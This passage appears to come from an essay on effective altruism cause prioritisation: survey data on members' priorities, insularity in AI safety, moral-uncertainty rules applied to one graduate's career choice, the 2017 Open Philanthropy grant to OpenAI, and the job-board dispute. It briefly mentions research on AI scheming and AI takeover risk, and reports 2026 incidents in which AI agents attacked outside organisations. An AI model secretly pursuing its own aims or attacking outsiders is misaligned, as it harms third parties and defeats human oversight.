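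Comparing causes has some of these features, since few people do it and good data are scarce. But a group falls into Zollman's trap only if evidence about an option stops arriving once the group gives it up. Whatever effective altruists do, AI companies will keep producing evidence about AI progress, and hospitals and health ministries will keep producing evidence about malaria. The danger is greater for wild animal suffering, because if the movement dropped it, there might be nobody left to show that dropping it was a mistake.

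The model fits choices within AI safety better. The field had only about 1,100 people in 2025 by McAleese's count, and its researchers read one another's findings within days. Its experiments can be hard to interpret, and a research approach that nobody tries produces no results. The theory therefore supports Reardon's wish for independent thinkers inside AI safety at least as strongly as his wish for members who work on other causes. It doesn't imply that any particular person has a duty to leave AI, because the benefit comes from the mixture of people, and a few may be enough to provide it.

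### What members and leaders think

Organisations can change direction without their members changing their opinions. The best evidence on opinion is the 2024 EA Survey. Ballan summarises answers from about 1,850 people in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, about the same share as for global health and poverty, and 62% rated biosecurity that highly. AI received the highest rating from 35% of people, compared with 30% for global health.

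These ratings have changed a lot since the first survey in 2015, when global health was clearly ahead. Most causes gained support until 2020. Since then, climate change, mental health and nuclear security have lost support, while AI and animal welfare have kept rising, so support for AI has grown without reducing support for animal welfare. In the 2019 survey, Rethink Charity found that 42% of respondents had switched their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future. These figures could mean that good arguments persuaded them or that newcomers came to agree with the people around them.

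Commitment to the movement predicts these views better than age, gender or anything else in the survey. The table shows how three groups would, on average, divide the movement's resources. The third column comes from a Rethink Priorities survey of 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting for leaders of community-building organisations.

| Share of resources for | All members | Highly engaged members | Leaders |
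|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term causes, including AI | 35.0% | 38.9% | 45.2% |
| Near-term causes that help humans | 36.6% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| Near-term causes that help animals | 24.3% | 26.1% | 23.8% |

People nearer the centre of the movement favour long-term causes more, but even the leaders would have given slightly more money to the two groups of near-term causes combined. Asked about particular causes, the leaders gave 26.8% of the money to AI, 15.7% to global health and 14.7% to farmed animals. Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%. AI's share had hardly changed since a similar survey in 2019, while the shares for global health and farmed animals had each risen by more than five percentage points. The leaders also leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than the movement's other ideas, whereas leaders a year earlier had been clearly more favourable.

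Only twenty-five people took part, and they had half an hour to answer. The organisers had chosen them partly for their work on branding and funding, and the change since 2023 may simply reflect who was invited. Still, the results suggest that the leadership had not made up its mind. Two months after Rethink Priorities published them, 80,000 Hours announced its move to AI.

Both surveys do show one kind of narrowing, a decline in support for research on how to prioritise causes. Members' support for it fell between 2020 and 2024. Among leaders, the share of money for such research fell from 9.4% in 2019 to 5.5% in 2024. These declines fit Reardon's charge better than any of the figures on AI. Yet members also tended to agree that they had learned a lot from people who prioritised other causes, so they still saw some value in having a mix of priorities.

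All of this predates the period in dispute. Sleegers and Moss (2024), in *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, invited responses from 9 December 2024, over three months before 80,000 Hours' announcement. No later survey seems to have appeared, and a reader commenting on Ballan's summary asked why there had been none in 2025. Opinion may have narrowed since then. MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* suggests this when it says some people see effective altruism as a legacy movement that will fade away. Until someone repeats the survey, the evidence supports only the claim that organisations have narrowed their focus.

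A more recent poll covers only people who already work on extreme risks. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%. They also disagreed about strategy. Most wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and on average they slightly favoured less work on the danger of AI systems taking over by themselves. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three fields most in need of much more money or staff.

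They agreed much more closely about timing. The middle half gave dates between 2031 and 2036 for an even chance of AGI. In a separate 2023 survey, 2,778 published AI scientists were asked about full automation of work, and the middle half of their answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. That question was stricter and the survey is now old, so the dates aren't comparable, but the difference in spread is still striking.

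According to one critic of the summit survey, such agreement can arise when organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, ask them to read memos by prominent holders of those ideas, poll them, and then report that leaders agree. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them. The reply did not address how guests were chosen. A second critic suggested checking whether organisers had invited the sharpest opponents of the consensus in each camp, which would be a fairer test than counting the camps represented.

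### Is AI safety insular?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the same complaint about the AI safety field more broadly. It describes heavy overlap between funders, researchers and training programmes. METR, for example, began as a project of another safety group. That group's founder later led safety at the United States government's AI standards centre and is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Many researchers live, work and socialise with one another in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. They often publish on their own forums, where they get quick replies but outside experts seldom look.

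Transformer gives two examples of the harm this may do. The first is in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how AI models function from their internal parts. Interest in it has surged, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety attributes to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and certain grantmakers. Specialists in language processing complain that the newcomers rediscover existing methods. The second is in research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. One group of researchers has compared this work with the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists badly wanted to find language and read too much into what the animals did. The group takes the risk of scheming seriously, but worries that a small, overlapping set of authors who expect dangerous AI will over-interpret signs of it.

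Researchers have reasons to skip outside review. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, and by then the models have changed. Peer review in computer science is also poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to chatbots. But the case for speed is strongest if very powerful AI is close, so the researchers who expect it soonest have the best excuse to skip review, even though their forecasts are among the beliefs that most need it.

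Defenders of the movement answer that its members criticise one another unusually well. One writer who works for Forethought became more confident in the movement's leading thinkers after meeting them. Several times he told MacAskill about an argument he had been considering for days, and MacAskill raised strong objections he had not thought of. The writer also points out that almost all effective altruists reject the popular claim that AI uses alarming amounts of water, though the claim would suit people who want the public to fear AI. He credits the movement with worrying about pandemics and AI years before most people did.

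The water example is good because it shows people rejecting a convenient argument. His use of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a top moral priority, is much weaker. He counts its wide acceptance in the movement as a success, but as a reader objected, longtermism is a value commitment, so members cannot cite their agreement with it as proof that they reason well. The reader also complained that 80,000 Hours had presented a video about AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, as research-based when the forecast relied heavily on guesses. Another reader agreed about the presentation but credited the forecasters for later pushing back their predicted date.

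The movement tolerates criticism and even funds some of it. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published the attack on insularity. Reardon's 2026 essay has a score of 289 on the movement's own forum, where some members' votes count for more than others'. This tolerance keeps critics from being silenced, but the commenter who works outside AI had other complaints. They found that conferences offered them less each year, that few people there could help with their work, and that some looked down on it.

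## One graduate with several moral views: can a single career be diversified?

Moral views can conflict within one person as well as between members of a community. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a hypothetical graduate called Lisa, whose concern has widened from the people near her to all humans and then to animals. When she encounters the arguments for protecting the long-term future, her earlier efforts seem futile, and she decides within seconds to devote her life to that cause. Then she notices how few people share her new priorities and wonders whether she made a mistake.

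Lisa faces moral uncertainty, meaning she doesn't know which moral view is correct, and learning more facts might not settle it. In the post's example, she has 60% credence, or degree of belief, in impersonal views, which aim for the greatest total wellbeing, and 40% in person-affecting views, on which an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The post ranks three causes on each set of views, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. The long-term future comes first on impersonal views, humans alive today come first on person-affecting views, and animals come second on both. Weighted by her credences, the future scores 1.2, animals 1 and humans alive today 0.8.

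With 50% credence in each set of views, all three causes tie. The writer therefore assigned numbers to how strongly each set favours each cause, and the future then came first even at 50%. But the numbers were guesses, and animals fell surprisingly far behind because the writer had assumed without noticing that person-affecting views give them no weight.

Lisa would find it much harder to divide her career among the three causes than to divide a donation, and most of the arguments for spreading resources come from people who give away money.

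### Why a large funder spreads its money

The best-known of these arguments comes from Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 2016 he explained why it practised "worldview diversification", which meant putting significant resources behind every worldview it found highly plausible, though not necessarily in equal shares. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, partly moral and partly factual, that favours one kind of giving.

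Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. He estimated that campaigns against cages do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as bed nets if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's, and no good if hens don't matter. Only a narrow range of moral weights would make the two causes about equally good, so one of them is probably far better. A philanthropist won't go bankrupt if its grants do no good, so a funder that wants the highest expected value might back only its best guess.

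His main answer was diminishing returns. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others, and spending ten times as much on any of them does only twice as much good. Spreading the money equally produces 14 units of good (5 from the best and 1 from each of the other nine), while concentrating it on the best produces 10. The advantage of spreading grows if the funder has misjudged some of the worldviews. If one of the ten would really produce 1,000 units from an equal share and another would produce none, but the funder doesn't know which, spreading produces at least 1,008 units, while concentrating produces about 208 on average.

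The argument for diversifying fails if one worldview is much better than the others: more than nine times as good, using Karnofsky's figures and assuming no hidden mistakes. Karnofsky accepted that a difference of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

Diminishing returns also give Lisa no reason to divide her career, because one person's work hardly changes the value of the next hour spent in a field. Her own hours probably have increasing returns at first. If every field takes five years to learn, she would have 35 productive years in a 40-year career spent in one field, but only 20 if she worked in four.

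Karnofsky's next reason was about fairness between people with different values. He imagined them making a deal before knowing how much money each would have. They might agree that anyone who ended up with vastly more than the rest should put some of it into the causes that mattered most to the others. By his figures, the rich person would achieve half as much by their own values, while the others would gain a great deal. Lisa doesn't have vastly more than anyone else, so the deal would require little of her, though it might require more of a movement whose members make up much of a small field.

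He also wanted to be able to change his mind. A funder with staff in many causes can expand quickly in whichever one later looks best, and can advise donors who disagree with it. This reason does apply to Lisa, but she can act on it without working on two causes. Experience in statistics, management or government would be useful in both AI policy and global health, while several years spent on a narrow question about AI models might not be.

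The remaining reasons were practical. Working in many fields lets a funder apply lessons from one to another, show the public what it values, and keep its staff interested when one cause makes no progress. It also gives the funder enough separate bets to learn whether its judgement is good. Some variety might help Lisa's morale, but she won't have enough careers to build a track record. Karnofsky did not think worldview diversification made sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

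Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* restates the policy with four worldviews, which favour global health and wellbeing, preventing global catastrophes, scientific progress, and the inclusion of animals. It puts most weight on the possibility that there is no common scale for comparing such views, a point Karnofsky had treated more tentatively. The funder therefore allocates money largely by how credible it finds each view, and accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard.

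This reason applies fully to Lisa, because the lack of a common scale doesn't depend on whether someone is allocating a billion dollars or a career. Coefficient Giving nevertheless thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on one area. That advice fits the argument from diminishing returns much better than the argument about scales, since someone with $1,000 can split it as easily as a billionaire can split a fortune. Lisa has the same moral problem as the funder, but she can't split her career between areas the way the funder splits its money.

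### Two views and two jobs

Suppose Lisa has to choose between a job in AI risk and a job in global health. She has 50% credence in view A, which gives great weight to future generations, and 50% in view B, which is concerned with helping people now. The jobs have these values:

| | On view A | On view B |
|---|---|---|
| AI work | 10 | 0 |
| Health work | 1 | 8 |

The leading rule for such cases is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view supports an option. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses the rule at book length. Lisa multiplies each figure by her credence in the view and adds up the results for each option, as in an expected value calculation. AI work gets 5 and health work gets 4.5, so by this rule she should work on AI.

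If we halve the figures for view A, AI work is worth 5 and health work 0.5. Someone who holds view A has no reason to object, since AI work is still ten times as good as health work. The change is like giving a distance in miles instead of kilometres. But AI work now gets 2.5 overall and health work 4.25, so Lisa should work in health. Cutting view A's figures by only 12% would also have changed the answer.

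The calculation adds numbers from two different scales, and neither view contains a rule for converting one into the other. Lisa could assume that a life saved today is worth the same on both views. Health work would then be worth 8 on each, and AI work, still ten times as good on view A, would be worth 80 there. Overall, AI work would win by 40 to 8. Or she could give the views equal influence by making the gap between best and worst the same on each, and then the two jobs would tie exactly. Both methods are defensible, and nothing in the example makes either of them the right one.

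Some philosophers doubt that there is a common scale for comparing moral views. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant give the example of a strict view on which acts are either permitted or forbidden, and a utilitarian view on which outcomes are only better or worse. It is hard to see how to match a number on one view to a number on the other.

Very large stakes cause a further problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. If AI work were worth a million on view A, Lisa should choose it even if her credence in that view were one in 100,000. A view that counts every possible future person can easily produce numbers that large. Some philosophers accept this result, and others take it as a sign that the rule is wrong.

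The example also assumes that AI work is worth nothing on view B, which is doubtful. A reader of *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, a forum post that questions whether such work is good in expectation, replied that preventing extinction would be good for everyone now alive. 80,000 Hours makes the same point. If AI work were worth 4 on view B, it would win by 7 to 4.5 on the original scale and by 4.5 to 4.25 on the halved scale.

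Moral uncertainty is therefore a weaker objection if AI risk is as serious as those who prioritize it think, at least for someone unsure between moral views on which humans matter. The reader added that one must still compare AI work with animal welfare and poverty relief. The danger to living people does little to settle that comparison for someone whose main concern is the suffering of farmed animals.

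### Bargaining and the moral parliament

Some rules don't require Lisa to choose a scale. The simplest is to follow whichever view she finds most likely. This rule gives no answer if she has 50% credence in each of two views, and it takes no account of how much is at stake. It also depends on how she counts views. If she had 60% credence in view A but divided it into two versions at 30% each, view B would become her favourite at 40%, although she still thought it more likely false than true.

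Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, propose that she imagine a negotiation. Each negotiator wants the best result on one view, and has bargaining power in proportion to Lisa's credence in it. Using a solution from the mathematician John Nash, she picks whatever maximises

(gain on view A)^p × (gain on view B)^(1 − p)

where p is her credence in view A, and the gains count from what would happen if the talks failed. Suppose that failure means the worst result on each view. If Lisa takes the AI job with probability q, the gain is 9q on view A and 8(1 − q) on view B. At 50% credence the product is largest when q is one half, so she should toss a coin. Halving view A's figures turns 9q into 4.5q, which lowers every product by the same factor and leaves the coin toss as the answer. With 60% credence in view A, she should take the AI job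 with a probability of 60%.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a weakness, because people who want to split a donation between poverty and animals would not usually be just as happy to toss a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. The answer also depends on what is assumed to happen if the talks fail, and no assumption is obviously right when the negotiators are imaginary. In the 2019 draft, they tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published paper (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024), they called it an open question which approach was better.

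Bargaining is more helpful when a compromise is available. Suppose a biosecurity job is worth 7.3 on view A and 5.6 on view B, which is 70% of the possible gain on each. Both negotiators would prefer that job to an even chance of all or none of the gain. The job also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 6.45.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) replaces the negotiators with a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to Lisa's credence in it. The delegates bargain believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions. Lisa then takes the option with the most votes instead of holding the lottery, so she never ends up with an option that almost every delegate opposed.

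The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Two jobs, 50% in each view | The same, with view A's figures halved | Two jobs, 60% in view A | Biosecurity job added, 50% in each view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite view | No answer | No answer | AI | No answer |
| Expected choiceworthiness | AI | Health | AI | Biosecurity |
| Bargaining | Coin toss | Coin toss | 60% chance of AI | Biosecurity |
| Moral parliament | Tied vote | Tied vote | AI | Probably biosecurity |

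Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament has its own defect, because its majority preferences can form a cycle. With three views, one majority of delegates might prefer AI to health, another health to animal welfare, and a third animal welfare to AI. Lisa's career could then depend on which two jobs happened to be open when she applied.

Three of the four rules in the table would lead Lisa to take a good compromise, so she should probably look for one before worrying about which rule is correct. Whether biosecurity qualifies depends on her credences and her fit. For someone who thinks advanced AI could soon kill many living people, AI risk work may itself be a good compromise.

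### Career and donations together

Bargaining can also give different answers depending on how many decisions Lisa considers at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is torn between a utilitarian view, on which the donation matters much more than the killing, and common-sense morality, on which the reverse is true. If she bargains over each choice separately, she settles each with a coin toss. If she bargains over both together, she lets the two die, as common-sense morality recommends, and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, as the utilitarian view recommends, because those are the choices that matter more on each view.

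Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining, because there is no principled way to decide which choices belong together. But it is also useful for Lisa, who will have an income as well as a job. Suppose working on AI is worth 9 on view A and donating to it is worth 1. On view B, working in health is worth 4 and donating to it is worth 6, because health charities need her money more than her labour. Choosing her job and her donations by two coin tosses would be worth 5 on average on either view. Working on AI and donating to health is better on both, at 9 on view A and 6 on view B.

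Donations are easier to divide because money comes in small units. Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that someone with 30% credence in a moral view should use 30% of their resources as that view recommends. They admit that this gives no guidance when the options are all or nothing, as when one must decide whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. Dividing money this way can also be wasteful. A donor torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong could fund fertility treatment and contraception equally, but the effects would cancel out, and buying bed nets would be better on both views.

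They therefore suggest a "moral marketplace", where imaginary representatives of a person's moral views each own a share of that person's resources and trade whenever both sides would gain. Plant (2022) explored an earlier version of the idea in *Wheeling and dealing*. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor who could give 60% of her earnings to global health and the rest to protecting the future. But the donor's moral views agree about where she should work, and Lisa's do not.

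### Three ways to spread one person's effort

*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* addresses this question. Its author, Johan, had spent two years working only on AI safety and had come to doubt that anyone could know whether it was good in expectation. One reason was moral uncertainty. A utilitarian who weighs happiness against suffering might want humanity to spread through space, while one who cares only about reducing suffering might dread it, since people could take factory farming with them. The other was complex cluelessness, the lack of any principled way to weigh the good and bad long-run effects of an action. He proposed three careers for people with such doubts.

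The first is a career that serves many causes, such as research on priorities, advising donors or building the effective altruism community. Lisa would not have to commit to one moral view. However, she would have little control over how others used her work, and her employer might change direction, as 80,000 Hours did in 2025. Johan also worried that a few such organisations could steer the whole movement, so that one mistake would affect everyone.

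Earning to give allows Lisa to divide her effort exactly as she likes and to change the shares every year. If AI systems come to do most intellectual work, money might also achieve more than human labour. Johan found this quite plausible, but he conceded that donors might have little influence by then, or little left to fix. In the meantime, a high income could weaken her commitment to giving. And if AI risk work needs people more than money, as Coefficient Giving's recent statements suggest, she would lose some of the value that a direct job has on view A. The loss would be smaller on view B if health charities mainly need money.

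Her remaining option is to specialise and rely on the community as a whole to diversify. She would build expertise and work with people who share her aims, but she might find it hard to leave if her views changed, because her reputation and friendships would be tied to the field. Johan doubted that this defence was enough for someone about to choose AI safety. He wrote that the community already gave the field a lot of attention, so people who accept his doubts should give more weight to personal fit and to how neglected a cause is.

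Johan's case for hedging is weaker if he has no idea whether AI safety does more good than harm. A reader pointed out that being unsure how much good a cause does can justify giving it a share, but not if you have no idea whether it does good at all. Johan agreed, and accepted that on this assumption even a community should leave AI safety out of its mix. The three careers therefore make more sense for Lisa, who thinks AI work would be very good on one view and worthless on another, than for Johan.

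### Specialists in a community that specialises alike

The best reply to Johan came from a reader who also wanted diversification, but only at the level of the community. The reader argued that one person's work is too small to cause diminishing returns, and that someone who maximises expected value has no reason to fear the chance of doing no good. Another reader objected that Johan's argument rested on not knowing how to value the outcomes. That objection is correct, but it doesn't show that Lisa should divide her time. If half the members of a community work on AI and half on health, each can specialise full-time while the community still gives weight to both views.

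However, the reply doesn't ensure that people will divide evenly between the two causes. Suppose 1,000 people have Lisa's credences and use the original scale. Each calculates that AI work is worth 5 and health work 4.5, so all 1,000 go into AI. Nobody works in health, even though each of them thinks there is a 50% chance that this achieves nothing of value. If they had tossed coins, about 500 would have gone to each cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reject this defence of coin tosses because they think a rule for moral uncertainty should not also have to solve a coordination problem. But a community that relies on its members to spread themselves across causes still has to solve that problem.

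Moral disagreement can spread a community across careers without any coin tosses. On the original scale, anyone with more than 47% credence in view A will choose AI. If the 1,000 people have credences spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 530 of them choose AI and 470 choose health. If their credences are instead spread evenly from 50% to 60%, everyone chooses AI. The average credence in view A has risen by only five percentage points, but the community has lost all its health workers. Diversifying through the community therefore depends on its members continuing to disagree, or on someone coordinating them.

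Diminishing returns could also spread people across fields, if people notice them in time. Suppose the AI field starts with the 1,100 people McAleese counted in 2025, and the value of another entrant is inversely proportional to the field's size. On the original scale, about 120 more people would make the next Lisa indifferent between AI and health. If she instead assumes that a life saved today is worth the same on both views, it would take 4,400 more. So members who agree on every fact and hold the same credences could still disagree about whether the field is full.

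It can still be right for Lisa to choose AI, because on Lewis's argument the millions of people who already work in health count towards the balance. The objection applies more to advisers and funders, who can see where hundreds of people are going and direct some of them elsewhere.

Such coordination matters most for causes that nobody ranks first. In the forum post's original calculation, animals scored 1 whatever Lisa's credences were, and either the long-term future or humans alive today always scored at least as much. A thousand people with her rankings could all care about animals, differ widely in their other moral views, and still send nobody to work on factory farming. Coefficient Giving avoids this result by treating concern for animals as a separate worldview with its own share of the money.

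## The OpenAI grant and jobs at AI companies: could AI risk work do harm?

An AI career could make a catastrophe more likely. Critics who fear this often point to a grant that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made in 2017 to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

### A board seat and $30 million

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the work the money paid for. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the broader arrangement.

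Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably shape events far more than organisations that worked only on the risks. A funder on good terms with OpenAI could encourage alignment research there and make it more respectable elsewhere. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing AI, and said it was willing to spend a lot on a relatively small chance of a very large impact.

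Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. It had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the best organisations for such a partnership. It was right that OpenAI would become important, but people so close to the company were less likely to notice reasons to keep away from it.

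In *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, Johan suggests that the grant may have increased the risk of extinction by laying the foundation for a company that was about to become for-profit. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, Raemon (2024) thought that OpenAI had contributed substantially to the race between AI companies, and that it might be best understood as an ordinary profit-seeking company that had turned effective altruists into "a lukewarm ally". Karnofsky has since said that the board seat let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, while acknowledging that some people think the company has made the world worse.

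The money probably changed less than the critics suggest. OpenAI says its non-profit received about $130 million in total donations, so Open Philanthropy supplied a little under a quarter. That share was large, but OpenAI had other wealthy backers from the start, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. The grant may have mattered more as a signal to safety-minded researchers that OpenAI was a good place to work.

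Open Philanthropy gained less influence than it had hoped. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for allegedly being dishonest, but he returned within days after employees threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. But some former OpenAI employees went on to do useful work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. Amodei and others left in 2021 to start Anthropic, partly over disagreements about safety. The new company was more concerned with the risks, but it also added another competitor to the race. Nobody knows how many of these careers depended on the grant.

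Open Philanthropy planned to review each year whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. No full public answer seems to exist. Nine years later, people who know the history still disagree about whether the grant did good, even though they have much more information than the funder had in 2017.

### The dispute over job listings

People who apply to AI companies face a similar uncertainty. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024) gives the verdict "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks some jobs in safety research, safety policy and information security may be among the best anywhere for reducing the risk. But most jobs at these companies mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress towards transformative AI, and 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid those unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal. The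 proportion of safety jobs may also be falling. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that openings for people who bring products to market were increasing fast.

80,000 Hours advertises some of these jobs on its job board, but it has become stricter about which ones it lists. In February 2024, a staff member argued that working at a leading AI company, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. That spring, several senior safety researchers left OpenAI, reportedly in part because their team had not received the 20% of the company's computing power that OpenAI had promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The public also learned that the company had used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. By July, the only OpenAI jobs on the board were in security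 or directly concerned with safety.

Raemon wanted 80,000 Hours to remove those too. Some people could do good at OpenAI, Raemon accepted, but they would need unusual independence and a plan for dealing with the company, and a job board can't check for either. Some jobs might also be about safety in name only. After reading an advertisement for an alignment researcher, Raemon gave a 60% chance that the job mostly involved making AI more capable.

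Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied under Raemon's post that listing a job doesn't mean endorsing the employer. He argued that people protecting OpenAI's models would do good even if the company were reckless, because the world would be better off if competitors could not steal them. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations strengthen the case for security work that also keeps a company's own models contained. Barnes mostly trusted OpenAI's descriptions of its safety research teams, and said he would reconsider a team that published no relevant research within about a year. Raemon thought the broken promise about computing power was reason enough to stop trusting such descriptions.

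Another reader, Elizabeth, asked who would do good safety research at OpenAI but need a job board to learn it was hiring. She made an exception for security specialists, who might not think of applying. This is a good objection to most of the listings, but it also implies that they can do only limited harm. Jeff Kaufman, who argued against a blanket rule for excluding companies, thought listing the safety jobs had little value but also did little damage.

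The possible harm depends largely on whether readers take a job listing as approval of the company. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought many did, and suggested a separate section for employers that 80,000 Hours was not happy to endorse. He said he would reconsider if a survey showed that fewer than 10% of visitors read the listings that way. Habryka, another commenter, wanted a blunter warning that compared working at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company in the hope of making its products less harmful.

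80,000 Hours has made some concessions to its critics but has not removed every disputed job from its job board. By March 2026 it had posted a notice on the board saying that it did "not recommend almost any roles" at OpenAI and was confident only about those in safety and security. Removing the remaining jobs would have a limited effect unless other boards did the same. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, for example, has listed a $325,000 OpenAI job forecasting catastrophic risks under "Direct high impact".

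The board has meanwhile become much stricter about other causes. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced in July that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It would keep junior ones, partly because they teach skills that could be useful in AI later. 80,000 Hours accepted that work outside AI is more tractable, but thought the urgency and importance of AI outweighed this. It also conceded that "we could be wrong" and linked to other boards. The board will therefore have no malaria jobs for experienced specialists, though it may still list jobs for experienced safety researchers at companies that 80,000 Hours distrusts. Urgency is a good reason to prefer AI jobs that reduce the risk, but it doesn't show which jobs do.

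### How safety work can backfire

Safety research can make AI products more useful, which attracts customers and investment, speeds up development and leaves less time to deal with the risks. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its output. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as a step towards safer AI. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT, whose success intensified competition between AI companies.

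Christiano argued in 2023 that the research had still done more good than harm. He thought companies would have found other ways to make models useful, and that a delay would have led people to underestimate AI until progress became more abrupt. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that computing power could keep growing during a slowdown and make later progress faster. It guesses that much alignment research reduces the risk overall even when it speeds up AI, but says experts disagree sharply about which research does so. The worry applies most to methods that make models do what customers want, and less to protecting models from theft or testing them for dangerous abilities, because these do less to increase sales.

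Safety staff can also lend a company talent and credibility. OpenAI's promise of computing power for its safety team made the company look more committed to safety than it later proved to be. But safety staff can improve standards too. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy that tied its safety measures to what its models could do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic influenced them. However, these policies are voluntary, so companies can weaken them when they become inconvenient.

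80,000 Hours is not convinced by some people's argument that AI companies will fill their jobs anyway, so it is better if the person hired cares about safety. An employer usually offers a job to the candidate it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up. Its job board's policy is not to list jobs it considers harmful overall, even in the hope that a careful applicant would do less damage.

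An expert consulted by 80,000 Hours made a better case for taking such a job temporarily. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add 1/6,000 to that group. If the researcher later used the experience in a safety field of 1,100 people, they would add 1/1,100 there, a proportional increase over five times as large. This assumes that a proportional increase in safety work helps at least as much as the same increase in other AI research hurts. The expert also said that the argument about small effects doesn't apply to large companies or funders. It also doesn't apply to a job board that sends many people to the same companies.

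Even successful safety work could be bad if humanity survives and causes suffering on a huge scale, through factory farming in space or by creating digital minds that suffer. Johan notes that people already slaughter an estimated 100 billion animals a year. In his view, even a 10% chance that such practices continue leaves the value of preventing extinction unclear.

One reader replied that people could end factory farming before they settled space, and that a hostile superintelligence might create far more suffering than human settlers would. The second point weakens the objection to AI risk work in particular, because preventing an AI takeover usually means that people control the future instead of machines, and either future could contain great suffering. The objection applies more directly to preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone, because such a pandemic would leave nobody to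 build farms in space. Yet in its July announcement, 80,000 Hours described biosecurity as "robustly good" even apart from AI. Biosecurity is robustly good for people alive today, but someone who accepts Johan's worry about the distant future must apply it to biosecurity too.

### When the odds are nearly even

All these arguments create sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action does more good than harm. Suppose an AI career has a 52% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 48% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

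0.52 × 100 − 0.48 × 100 = 4

A career in global health that fairly reliably does 3 units of good would be slightly worse. But if the AI career has a 51% chance of helping, its expected value is only 2, and the global health career is better. The two careers tie at 51.5%. Nobody can estimate the effects of a career in AI that precisely, so two reasonable people who agree about almost everything could make opposite choices.

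Believing that AI is more dangerous doesn't remove the problem. If the career could do 1,000 units of good or harm, it would be worth 40 with a 52% chance of doing good and 20 with a 51% chance, so AI would be the better choice in both cases. With a 49% chance, however, it would be worth −20 instead of −2. Higher stakes strengthen the case for AI for someone who is fairly sure that the work is more likely to help than hurt, but weaken it for someone who thinks harm is more likely.

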